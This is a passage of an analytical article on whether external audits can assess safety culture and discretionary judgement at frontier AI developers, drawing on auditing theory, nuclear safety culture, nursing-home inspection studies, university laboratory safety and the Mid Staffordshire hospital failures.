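# Whether external audits can assess safety culture and discretionary practice in AI developers

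## What audits check, and what safety culture and discretion are

In an external audit, an outside body compares an organisation with stated criteria and reports its conclusion to others. The best-known audits are of company accounts, but auditors also examine factories, food producers and airlines, and the large accountancy firms now sell audits of artificial intelligence (AI).

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are hard to audit. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and an auditor can compare the company's conduct with it. Other things that make a company safe or unsafe are harder to write down. An engineer may doubt a test result and keep quiet about it. A manager may have to decide whether to delay a launch because a check needs another week.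 Safety culture is the usual name for the shared assumptions, norms and habits that shape how an organisation treats danger. Discretionary practice is what people do where rules leave the decision to their judgement. Outsiders were trying to assess both in hospitals, banks and nuclear plants long before anyone tried it in an AI company.

### How an audit works

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. According to *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), Romans used it for the official examination of spoken accounts. Modern auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders had put money into firms too large for them to watch, so an auditor examined the books on their behalf and gave them his opinion.

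Mökander describes an audit as a structured process for checking an entity's past or present behaviour against predetermined standards, regulations or norms. The auditor first fixes the scope, which is the set of departments, activities and dates the audit covers. Problems outside the scope are left out of the report, however serious they are. The auditor then fixes the criteria for judging what is in scope, which may be a law, a technical norm or the organisation's own policy. Safety auditors commonly use both law and company policy. In a definition that Mökander takes from Allford and Carson, they check whether how a business actually runs matches its own policies and its legal duties.

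The auditor then gathers evidence from documents, computer logs, interviews and sometimes a site visit. Much of it comes from the organisation being audited, and safety auditors often struggle to get what they need because they depend on that organisation's active cooperation. Mökander expects the same problem with AI, where intellectual property and privacy law restrict access further. Few auditors can read everything, so they sample. A random sample lets them calculate how much the unread material could differ from what they read. Choosing the riskiest items finds more faults but doesn't allow that calculation. The auditor then writes a short opinion stating whether the organisation met the criteria, with any exceptions, and people who never see the evidence act on that opinion. In a checklist audit, the simplest kind, the auditor confirms item by item that the required documents, controls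 or steps exist.

Inspection, supervision and model evaluation overlap with auditing, and people often use the terms interchangeably. An inspector visits a site to see its condition at first hand, usually with a legal right of entry, and may act on problems that aren't on a checklist, such as a smell of gas. Supervision is continuing oversight by a public authority that can demand information and order changes. A bank supervisor, for example, can question a bank at any time of year and follow up on an unsatisfactory answer, without having to reach a verdict. Model evaluation tests the AI system itself by giving it tasks, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and scoring its responses.

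Mökander makes a similar distinction between technology-oriented audits, which cover the properties and capabilities of AI systems, and process-oriented audits, which cover a provider's governance and quality management. He wants auditors to combine the two. A model may do well in every test even if the process behind it was flawed, for example because the staff who built it were afraid to mention an odd result. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal systems or staff, could in principle examine both the model and the process.

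### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group expanded the idea in 1988 and devoted a report to it in 1991 (IAEA, 1998).

That report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), gives the definition that many later documents repeat. An organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and its people's attitudes together ensure that nuclear safety issues get, ahead of everything else, "the attention warranted by their significance". Most of the difficulty is in judging that significance. The sociologist Susan Silbey, in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), cites Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear power plants in detail and thought the crux was deciding how significant an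 issue is in a particular setting.

The advisory group that coined the term "safety culture" conceded that personal dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, but said they lead to tangible signs that assessors can use to test the underlying attitudes. It divided safety culture into a framework, which managers are responsible for, and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. It also warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The group expected every operator who read the report to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of detailed questions. It intended organisations to use these to examine themselves, not as a yes/no checklist.

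The agency has still kept looking for ways to gauge safety culture. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a model that organisations can use to set goals, make changes and measure progress. The article quotes Caroline Pike, who advises national experts for the agency, as saying that culture is powerful because "it often affects our behaviour unconsciously". If she is right, an assessor can learn only a limited amount about a culture by asking people about it.

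An assessor would have to reach the three levels of culture described by Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as procedures, meetings and the safety team's place on the organisation chart. Espoused values are what people in the organisation claim to believe, in mission statements and speeches. Basic assumptions, the deepest level, are beliefs so settled that nobody bothers to state them, and newcomers learn them by watching who succeeds. In an AI developer, an artefact might be a release form with a box for safety concerns, and an espoused value might be a promise to delay any model that fails its tests. A basic assumption might be that a late objection helps nobody because a rival will launch next month anyway.

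nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, a blog, quotes Schein's advice on getting down to that level. The investigator should look for conflicts between the artefacts and the espoused values, then work out what is really driving the behaviour. An auditor is well equipped for half of this, since comparing conduct with stated policy is what auditors do all day. The other half is interpretation, and no criterion exists to hold the answer against.

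### Discretion, and why a checklist fits badly

The classic account of discretion is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face. These workers have too many cases and too little time, and their rules conflict or don't cover every situation, so they invent routines to get through the work. Lipsky argued that these routines and small decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually experience, whatever the legislature intended. Managers cannot simply abolish this discretion, because the job requires someone to respond to individual cases.

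The comparison with engineers at an AI developer is limited because they don't serve a queue of claimants, but the mechanism is similar enough. A safety framework may require "adequate" testing before a release, and a particular person then has to decide, close to a deadline, what counts as adequate in that case.

Organisations need discretion however well their rules are drafted. Silbey writes that they routinely succeed and recover from near disasters because workers interpret rules, adapt resources and work around obstacles instead of following the predetermined protocol. She mentions pilot training as an unusual case in which instructors teach people when to follow protocol and when to break it. An auditor who marks down every departure from procedure will therefore mark down some of the conduct that keeps the organisation safe.

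The same latitude can go badly wrong. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people see that an anomaly causes no disaster and come to treat it as routine. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Silbey, summarising Vaughan's work, attributes it to the same habits of mind that make ordinary work possible, since nobody could act if they had to understand every event afresh. Silbey also gives a slower example from the sociologist Thomas Beamish. Oil leaked into the Guadalupe Dunes in California for 38 years while the responsible agencies, which were set up to deal with sudden and dramatic spills, had no category for a continuous one.

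This makes an auditor's job difficult, because a team can log, review and accept each anomaly by the book, and its members will sincerely say in interviews that nothing is wrong. A helpful workaround and a dangerous drift can look the same on a form, and telling them apart requires knowing the work and what the people doing it were thinking. Checklist items must also be stated in advance, but discretion covers what hasn't been specified, and Schein's basic assumptions are by definition unstated. The organisation also usually knows what is on the checklist, so it can supply what the auditor is looking for.

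### Organisations that make themselves auditable

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), built a theory of modern government on that last point. In *The Audit Society* (first published in 1997), Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. According to LSE's summary of his research, states were moving away from governing directly and relying more on regulatory bodies and on organisations to control themselves, so somebody had to check that organisations were doing this effectively.

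The argument is roughly that outsiders want assurance about work, such as teaching or nursing, that is too large or too subtle for them to watch. The organisation responds by building a system of internal control, with written procedures, registers, review committees and numerical targets. Auditors examine this system because it leaves records, which the work itself often doesn't. Outsiders then take the auditors' opinion as assurance about the work, but this is justified only if well-documented controls go with good work, which nobody has checked. Meanwhile, managers have learned that records count, and they shift effort towards producing them. Numerical measures introduced to make organisations "auditable" and "inspectable" end up changing what the organisations do.

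An AI developer asked to show that it welcomes dissent could create a dissent form, count the forms submitted and review the count each quarter. An auditor could confirm that the form, the count and the review all exist, but staff may still not raise important concerns. Researchers who study nursing-home regulation call this ritualism, which means following procedures after losing sight of their purpose.

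Mökander reads Power as holding that the main function of financial auditing is to produce comfort, but he thinks this comfort has some value, since regular and open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust each other. Power has moved somewhat in the same direction. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) argues that auditing keeps expanding despite criticism because keeping an audit trail disposes people to go on keeping it. It adds that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting and may be value-enhancing". *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) presents this model as his reply to critics of the original thesis. The theory therefore gives a reason to check whether the records in a particular case are hollow, but it doesn't establish that they are.

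Sociologists have a more exact term for the gap that worries Power, which is the decoupling of policy from practice. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep daily work separate from those structures so that it can carry on. For example, a company may require two people to review each change, but one of them clicks "approve" without looking.

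Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar gap between policy and practice had distracted researchers from a more common and consequential gap between means and ends, in which people follow a policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, two reviewers might read every change carefully when the dangerous faults are of a type that reading can't reveal. Bromley and Powell expect that when an organisation insists on monitoring the relation between means and ends even though it is opaque, internal structures will grow more complex, reform will become perpetual, and resources will be diverted from the core goals.

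A competent audit can catch decoupling of policy from practice, given enough access. But even a perfect audit can miss decoupling of means from ends, because the organisation meets every criterion and the fault lies in the criteria. Enforcing compliance more strictly may make the second problem worse if staff lose the freedom to depart from a rule that isn't working. Frontier AI looks like an opaque field in this sense, since there is little track record for judging how much a given safeguard lowers the chance of a rare disaster.

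Even the simpler gap, between policy and practice, needs interpreting. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical outside pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some were intentional and others emerged without a plan. An auditor who finds approvals that nobody read has found a gap, but still doesn't know whether managers arranged it or no one was paying attention. The difference matters because penalties are better suited to deliberate evasion than to inattention.

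### Silbey's objection

Silbey doubts the assumption, made throughout the discussion so far, that safety culture exists for an assessor to find, given enough access. Her review covers the talk about safety culture that spread through newspapers and journals after the 1980s. She found no references to it before 1980, 570 in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007.

Silbey argues that writers on safety culture use three ideas of culture. Some treat it as an attitude that causes behaviour, and measure it with surveys. Others treat it as something managers can engineer through training, backup systems and constant learning. Researchers on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, take this approach. A smaller group, mostly sociologists, whose view Silbey shares, treats culture as emergent and indeterminate, something people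 make and remake as they work and no one can install or predict with confidence.

She objects to surveys partly on technical grounds. A questionnaire collects individuals' opinions at one moment, which some researchers call safety climate, and the analyst treats the combined answers as a culture. In her account, this has produced competing models and instruments that give unreliable guidance. She criticises high-reliability theory for a different reason. When an organisation with all the right features turns out to be unsafe, the theory's defenders either blame poor management or change the criteria of success. Because they can always defend the theory this way, it is no use as an audit standard.

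The more fundamental part of the objection is political. Silbey found hardly any mention of power, group interests, conflict or inequality in the writing that promotes safety culture. Junior staff often hold critical information but cannot convince their superiors, and a programme to improve everyone's attitudes does not change this. Appeals to safety culture can also shift blame. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries, but eight months later a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident.

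Some of her other examples are weaker. The judge who investigated the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash, in which 35 people died, called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. She faults him for aiming these recommendations on safety culture at labourers, but managers decide who gets hired, how long they train and how many hours they work. She also claims that talk of safety culture flourished just as governments were dismantling collective protections such as regulation and union power. This historical claim rests on two trends that rose together, and she says that neither necessarily caused the other.

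Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) also worry that narrowing culture to "safety culture" makes the concept less analytically rigorous, but they propose returning to sociology and anthropology for a better concept, which suggests they think there is something to study. Some of Silbey's own evidence suggests the same. She reports Vaughan's comparison of NASA with the American air traffic control system, where staff always discussed even the most minor mishaps openly, as a routine, and NASA staff did not. Vaughan, an outsider, found this difference in something very like safety culture by closely studying what people did, which few audits allow time for.

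If safety depends more on power and resources than on attitudes, as the political objection holds, some of it becomes easier to observe, because budgets, staffing, overtime and the formal authority to stop a release all leave evidence. An assessor who takes Silbey's argument seriously might examine who has overruled whom instead of surveying attitudes.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer requires a named safety lead to sign off on every release decision, including small updates to existing models. The developer has 4,000 of these decisions on file. An auditor draws 25 at random and finds a sign-off on each.

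If a share *p* of the file lacked a sign-off, the chance of drawing 25 complete records would be about (1 − *p*)^25. To find the largest *p* that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time, the auditor solves (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.11. She can then state with 95% confidence that at most about 11% of the file lacks a sign-off. In a file of this size, that could still be some 450 releases. A sample of 59 clean records would lower the limit to about 5%, and 299 would lower it to 1%.

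So the audit yields a real finding with a known margin of error. Now suppose there are two such developers. At the first, the safety lead held back nine releases last year and signed them after the engineers had fixed them. At the second, a safety lead was moved to another project after holding back a single release, and his successor signs every release. Both developers have a signature on every release, so any sample would be clean, and the auditor cannot use it to tell which developer she is auditing. She should give the same odds that the signers are free to refuse as she gave before the audit. Reading all 4,000 records would settle whether every release was signed, but it would not change those odds.

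The auditor could also look for drafts that a signer sent back, or records of when a release reached the signer and when it left. She could ask to speak privately with people who have refused to sign and find out what happened to them afterwards. This evidence would distinguish the two companies, at least this year, but it is harder to interpret. A year without refusals may mean that the engineers were careful or that the signers were frightened. And once the company knows that auditors count refusals, it can easily arrange a few harmless ones.

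### Reliability, validity and indeterminate risk

Three questions can be asked about any outside assessment of an organisation, whatever the industry. Would a second assessor have reached the same result? Did the assessment measure what it was supposed to measure? Did anyone know enough about the danger to write a standard for it?

Reliability is the degree to which two assessors of the same organisation reach the same result. The count of signatures is very reliable, since any two auditors with the same file would agree on it. Auditors would agree less on whether signers feel free to refuse, and sending in two teams separately would show how much less. Silbey's account of the West Virginia plant gives some idea of such disagreement. Federal workplace inspectors declared the plant in good working order before the accident, but afterwards called it "an accident waiting to happen" and cited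 hundreds of longstanding violations. The comparison is imperfect because the later inspectors knew about the accident and were looking for its causes. Still, if the violations were longstanding, the earlier inspectors had missed them.

Validity is the degree to which an assessment measures what it claims to measure. The signature count is a valid measure of signatures, but a hurried reader of the auditor's opinion could easily mistake it for a measure of safety culture. The natural way to test a measure of safety is to see whether organisations that score well have fewer accidents, but serious accidents are so rare that a clean history is weak evidence. By the same arithmetic as for the 25 records, and at the same level of confidence, a plant that has run for 25 years without a disaster could have a yearly chance of disaster as high as 11%, if that chance has stayed constant and each year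 is independent of the last. A young AI company has hardly any history to examine. Much of the checking of an assessor's conclusions therefore has to rely on near misses, leaked documents and later investigations.

Indeterminate risk is risk whose forms, likelihood or adequate safeguards are not known well enough to write a firm standard. Silbey takes an example from Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons. Planners had drawn up at least ten scenarios in which linked failures might accidentally set off a weapon. In 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four thermonuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, through a combination of events that was not in any of the scenarios. The conventional explosive in all four bombs went off, but there was no nuclear detonation because the designers had built the bombs to withstand a crash. The day before the crash, an auditor checking the weapons programme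 against its own list of scenarios could have found it fully compliant.

An auditor who checks an AI developer against its safety framework can make the same mistake, because the framework lists the dangers its writers had thought of. She could instead try to judge how well the company notices dangers nobody has listed, how quickly an odd result reaches someone with the authority to act, and whether that person would stop a launch because of it. Two assessors are least likely to agree on these questions, which concern culture and discretion.

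## Nursing homes and university laboratories under rules and under judgement

Hardly anyone has checked whether two inspectors sent to the same organisation would agree about it. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, knew of almost no figures on this for regulatory inspectors in any country, apart from those on nursing homes in the United States and Australia. Comparing these two countries is useful because they wrote their requirements differently. American inspectors enforced detailed rules about what a home must do in a given circumstance, while Australian inspectors applied broad standards that set a goal and left the home to work out how to reach it.

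John and Valerie Braithwaite, researchers at the Australian National University, changed their minds about rules because of their own results. When they began work in 1987, they believed that rules would produce more agreement than broad standards, since two people can read the same thermometer but may have different ideas of "privacy and dignity". They were embarrassed by Australia's standards and told American regulators that these were only a start.

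### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

By 1986 the American federal government had more than 500 separate requirements for nursing homes. Reforms that year cut the number to 357, but Congress added many more in 1987, and some states had two or three times as many of their own. Most inspectors were therefore checking over a thousand requirements. The Braithwaites attribute the growth to complaints from homes, consumer groups and legislators, who all wanted each broad requirement split into narrower ones. Homes said that vague requirements led to inconsistent ratings, consumer groups thought they were unenforceable, and legislators thought they gave inspectors too much freedom to do nothing.

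Australia introduced its 31 nursing home standards in 1987, after a series of scandals and two parliamentary inquiries. Governments, the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups negotiated the wording, and critics dismissed the result as "motherhood statements". One standard called for a homelike environment, and another for staff to respect residents' dignity.

### How far the inspectors agreed

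The Braithwaites and their colleagues watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States between 1988 and 1993. They also measured agreement between raters in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. An experienced nurse working for the researchers inspected it at the same time, without discussing the standards with the team. Each side rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before seeing the other's ratings. The two sides then compared notes and could change their ratings, both then and after the home had responded.

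The coefficient of agreement on a home's total score, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.93 before the two sides conferred and 0.96 afterwards. Disagreements on single standards can cancel out in a total, so agreement on each standard matters too. The two sides gave the same rating on the homelike environment, a standard the researchers had expected to be hopeless, in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% after.

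Percentages like these can flatter inspectors who pass nearly everyone. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two inspectors each passed 90% of homes at random, they would agree 82% of the time, and an observed agreement of 88% would give a kappa of only 0.33. If each passed half the homes, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. The later book *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.89 for the homelike environment and 0.83 to 0.87 for the proper use of restraints. There was also plenty to disagree about, because the nurses had tended to choose homes with problems. These homes met 18 of the 31 standards on average, against 23 for Australian homes generally.

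American studies produced much lower figures. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies between them, but only 8% appeared on both lists. In Tennessee, where the visits to 21 homes were a day apart, the second team repeated only 25% of the first team's citations, although it found twice as many deficiencies overall. The highest overlap was 58%, in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts where both teams were present at the same time.

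These numbers are not directly comparable with the Australian ones, because they leave out the requirements that both teams passed. If the Wisconsin inspectors had 500 requirements to rate, and the two teams between them cited about 22 deficiencies per home, about 20 of them on only one list, then they gave the same rating on some 480 requirements, or 96%. On that measure they look better than the Australians, who agreed on 88%. It is fairer to convert the Australian ratings into an overlap between lists of failures, though the conversion is rough. If each side in the Australian test failed a typical home on 13 standards and they agreed on 88% of all ratings, they would have differed on about four standards. Some 11 failures would then have been on both lists and 15 on at least one, an overlap of about 73%. The Australian inspectors probably did agree more, but their lead over the best American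 study is modest, and overlap is more likely when failures are common.

Better support for the Braithwaites comes from within the United States. Researchers in Wisconsin asked pairs of nursing-home professionals to rate homes on just 11 criteria and obtained an average reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this measure barely correlated with the number of citations government inspectors issued (0.12). So American raters could agree about a nursing home's quality, but inspections based on the long list of regulations didn't measure the quality they agreed on.

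### Why more rules produced less agreement

Inspectors couldn't check a thousand requirements in a few days, so they chose among them. One inspector told the researchers that his colleagues cited about 10% of their state's regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others. At the end of a visit, a team would list the problems it had noticed and find a regulation for each one. The team leader then ticked "met" for the remaining regulations without reading them. In one home the food was so bad that the inspectors couldn't examine it properly in the time allowed, so they passed the home on every dietary requirement and booked a dietician, who failed it on many of them two weeks later.

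The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, which was the opposite of what legislators had wanted. Inspectors formed a general view that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. They could record the same problem once or several times, and choose a regulation that made it a repeat offence or one that carried no real consequences. They based these choices partly on how hard they thought the home was trying.

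Attempts to standardise the collection of evidence had similar effects. When New York evaluated a new inspection method, one inspector was told to judge the treatment of a pressure sore from the patient's chart. She watched the treatment instead and found the care inadequate. The evaluators counted this as an error because she had done more than her instructions required. Until 1990, American inspectors had to select residents at random. Some cheated by adding a neglected resident they had met while walking round the home. The researchers once watched four nurses argue for 37 minutes about whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for sampling.

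An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards. After the visit, the inspectors went through them one at a time, listing what they had seen for and against the home. If they lacked evidence on a standard, they had to collect it, because they would have to explain every rating to the home's managers. They settled the meaning of vague words by asking residents. Two homes owned by the same company could serve identical food and get different ratings, because inspectors were judging whether the residents liked it. Confused residents sometimes misled the inspectors, who usually corrected the mistake using other evidence. In a study of 889 disagreements between inspectors and directors of nursing, the directors blamed misinformation from residents in only 3%.

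An inspector in Chicago noticed that a man and a woman in adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which was against the regulations. Neither could use the toilet, and moving would have upset them both. He let it pass, but warned the managers that another inspector might not. Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that an Australian team would not have faced this dilemma, because it only had to ask whether the residents were worse off.

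This way of settling disputes relies on someone whose own experience answers the question, such as a resident who can tell an inspector whether she has enough privacy. Nobody at an AI developer can say from experience whether the company has tested enough for a rare disaster, because most of the people the tests should protect are outside the company and have never experienced such a disaster.

### Ritualism in the homes

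Braithwaite and colleagues borrow the term "ritualism" from the sociologist Robert Merton to describe following procedures without regard to their purpose. Their clearest example is a nursing home in a large American city, which they visited with inspectors after a patient's death. They saw a rat there, staff had no training in resuscitation, and a doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets. Regulators had earlier ordered the home to write goals into its residents' care plans, and it had done so. One resident's goal was to smoke in their room only three days a week, and another's was to keep food out of a purse three days a week. An auditor who checked only that each plan contained a goal would have passed them all.

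The inspectors also made only a token effort. They thought the home should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer for another home had recently given them a gruelling time and they couldn't face going through that again.

Measurement can create ritualism. Researchers might find that attendance at social activities is a good sign of a home's quality and that inspectors can count it consistently. Once homes know that attendance counts, staff wheel in sleeping residents to raise the numbers. Managers openly told the Braithwaites that they built paper trails to match whatever the inspectors checked. Two inspectors who both trust the paper trail will agree. If a third observes how staff treat residents, her ratings will differ from theirs, and this disagreement will lower the system's measured reliability.

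### Objections to broad standards

The Braithwaites accept that Australian inspectors may have agreed with each other partly because they didn't investigate very thoroughly. One standard required homes to help residents keep control of their finances. Inspectors asked a manager to explain the system, looked at some documents and asked residents whether they had any problems. Two teams doing this would usually agree, but a team that went through the accounts might find fraud. American inspectors had to observe staff giving out medicines, and often found errors in 10% or more of cases. Australian inspectors regularly missed such errors on their first visit. A detailed rule has an advantage for known dangers that can be counted, because it requires inspectors to check for them.

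Broad standards also depend heavily on the people applying them. The test compared only inspectors from the same state, who agreed closely, but the Braithwaites' own fieldwork suggested serious inconsistency between states. In addition, 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. The vague wording may have worked because nurses already shared an idea of good care. People assessing AI developers have had much less time to form a shared idea of good practice.

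Vagueness may favour the organisation under inspection, since a home can more easily contest a breach of "dignity" than a missing signature. The industry may also get to weaken the wording. *Industry led aged care*, a page by the campaigning group Aged Care Crisis, reports that when Australia later rewrote its standards, an industry body asked the government to change "continuously" monitoring the quality of care to "regularly", and the government agreed. But the teams in the reliability test were not lenient, since a typical home failed 13 standards. The Braithwaites argue that detailed law favours large companies, which can pay lawyers to find a way round it.

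A review published by the UK Government found little systematic evidence comparing regulation by goals with regulation by rules. It also found that regulators rarely use either in pure form, because they usually add guidelines to goals and exceptions to rules.

Australia used the process that the Braithwaites admired for only ten years, from 1987 to 1997. From October 2018 to March 2021, a national inquiry, the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, examined the regime then in place. Its final report, quoted in ALGA's *Root and branch reform needed in aged-care sector* (2021), attributed substandard care both to poor providers and to "fundamental systemic flaws" in the system's design and governance. It said the law had focused for too long on providers' funding requirements. According to HelloCare's *They've got to do something* (2021), the commissioners found that the regulator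 had "not demonstrated strong and effective regulation" and had paid too little attention to outcomes for older people. The commissioners recommended abolishing the regulator in its current form. A new Aged Care Act took effect in November 2025, according to the Queensland Public Advocate's *Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety*.

The Royal Commission did not judge the earlier process, so its findings don't refute the Braithwaites, and the complaint about outcomes resembles the one they made about American inspection. Their evidence still looks less reassuring in hindsight, because the process they measured relied on trained inspectors, long discussions and the industry's cooperation, which broad wording could not preserve once the government changed course.

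### Safety staff in university laboratories

Nursing-home inspectors know what good nursing looks like, but scientific research is harder for outsiders to follow. The best account of how anyone governs scientists' discretion comes from people who worked beside them. For *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) spent six years studying safety at an American research university they call Eastern, which had more than 500 laboratories. Silbey also doubts that an assessor can find safety culture.

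Eastern had no record of toxic emissions, spills or radioactive leaks when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it in 1999. In five days the inspectors recorded over 3,000 violations, though they regarded all but one as minor. The major failing was that the inspectors couldn't tell who was responsible for what. Some laboratories had never had an accident but could not show what they did to prevent one. The university settled with the agency and promised to build a safety management system with manuals, checklists and a database.

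It also created the job of safety coordinator, with one for each department or one shared between smaller departments. Coordinators had some laboratory experience and general knowledge of safety. The university already had specialists in radiation, biological hazards and chemicals, who knew far more about the dangers but mostly ignored the coordinators. The official checklist was little help either. One item was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", with no definition of "stored appropriately" or "when not in use". When one coordinator asked a specialist how many feet of a corridor had to be clear, the specialist said that he judged each corridor separately.

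The coordinators began meeting weekly to compare what they had seen. They spent a long time trying to work out what scientists could pour down the sink. They heard that bleach made blood safe to pour away, but a training course had taught them that even coffee was too acidic for the drain. Some scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified everything. The coordinators asked specialists, scientists, a spouse and colleagues elsewhere, and one coordinator used a contact in the buildings department to find out how the plumbing worked.

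They discovered that one old building once had a treatment facility, so specialists had rightly allowed its scientists to pour more down the drain than others could, but had never explained why. When the scientists moved to other buildings, they kept the habit and taught it to younger colleagues. Some buildings from the 1960s had acid-neutralising tanks, but later renovations had removed or disconnected many of them. The coordinators eventually got the university to put a sticker above laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every laboratory. The coordinators agreed but wanted a simple rule that people would follow, and they could still allow exceptions where a sink had its own treatment tank.

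Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. The people responsible for compliance see the organisation as people, habits and equipment that depend on one another, and use their connections within it to keep daily practice close to the rules, without expecting a perfect match. They discuss where practice departs from the rules, ask anyone who might know why, put the conflicting accounts together and agree on something workable.

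This worked with scientists partly because the coordinators had little power over them. Huising and Silbey explain in a later article, *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (2013), that laboratories often escape rules because professors have high status and outsiders can't easily follow their work. The coordinators spent time watching that work and could explain their advice in terms that made sense within it. The specialists had expertise but gave instructions without reasons, which is how advice that was safe for one building became unsafe in another.

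Familiarity with the work also affects how an assessor should interpret attitudes. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, compared biology and chemistry departments with similar hazards. Both came to comply with the law, but the chemists regarded safety as part of science and the biologists as part of the setting where they did it. Safety staff had adapted to each group. The biologists might well have scored lower on a safety culture questionnaire because of an attitude that did not affect their compliance.

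### What an outside auditor could borrow

The evidence from Eastern is detailed but narrow. Huising and Silbey studied one university, chosen because its leaders were unusually committed and willing to spend money. They offer no accident figures showing that laboratories became safer. More than a decade later, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2023), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, still found little empirical evidence assessing the inspection systems that many laboratories had adopted.

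Much of what the coordinators did would be difficult for an outside auditor. Their jobs had few fixed duties, so they could spend weeks on the history of the plumbing, while an auditor would have a defined scope and a deadline. Scientists told them about practices that broke the rules, and might have been more guarded with someone who reported violations to the government. The coordinators were also free to settle for "good enough". If an auditor makes the same allowances, readers of her report can't easily tell whether she understood the work or was just lenient.

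An auditor could easily have missed the coordinators' contribution. The management system did not record their collaboration, and senior administrators attributed its results to a few talented individuals. An auditor who relied on the system's records and interviews with those administrators would have credited the manuals and the checklist.

Yet the coordinators could not have done it without an outsider. Before the 1999 inspection, safety staff had failed to persuade the managers just below the top that safety mattered. Huising and Silbey argue that relational regulation requires a credible threat of outside review, unscheduled time and bosses who don't interfere. When the EPA returned in the seventh year, it lifted its order even though it knew that some laboratories still broke rules some of the time. It was satisfied because the university now had a way to find and respond to breaches.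 An outside auditor can test that without knowing every laboratory, for example by picking a recent breach and tracing who noticed it, whom they told and what changed.

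## Hospitals where ratings, accreditation and inspection fell short

Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands had a formal system for finding and responding to its own failures, as the EPA wanted the university called Eastern to have. Staff could file incident reports, patients could complain, and managers kept registers of risks, which committees reviewed. Yet between 2005 and 2009, many patients went without food, pain relief or help to reach a toilet. During those years, outside bodies rated the hospital's services as fair or good and gave its managers more independence.

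The Healthcare Commission, the regulator that had issued those ratings, eventually investigated. Its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) is the main account of what had gone wrong. The government then asked a barrister, Robert Francis, to hear from the people affected. His *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010) set out what patients, staff and directors told him. He chaired a second inquiry, which reported in 2013 on the outside bodies that had missed the problem.

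### Who approved the trust, and on what evidence

Stafford Hospital belonged to the Mid Staffordshire trust, one of the public bodies that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). The Healthcare Commission, which rated every trust once a year, gave Mid Staffordshire one star for 2004/05, "fair" for the quality of its services in 2005/06 and 2006/07, and "good" for 2007/08. In 2006/07 it also judged that the trust fully met the core standards, but rated it "weak" against new national targets.

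The Commission published the "good" rating in October 2008, six months into its investigation of the trust. In May its investigators had been so worried by the accident and emergency (A&E) department that they held an urgent meeting with the chief executive and then sent a formal letter requiring action. The rating came out anyway because it was based largely on the trust's self-assessment. The Commission noted on its website that the investigation was under way and that it would review the rating afterwards.

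Monitor, a separate regulator, had made Mid Staffordshire a "foundation trust" on 1 February 2008, which freed it from central government control and let it borrow money and keep its surpluses. Francis did not believe the directors had set out to deceive anyone in their application, but he thought their declarations about the quality of care showed that they profoundly misunderstood their responsibilities. In his 2013 report, he added that Monitor had concentrated on finance and corporate governance, and that the two regulators had shared too little information with each other.

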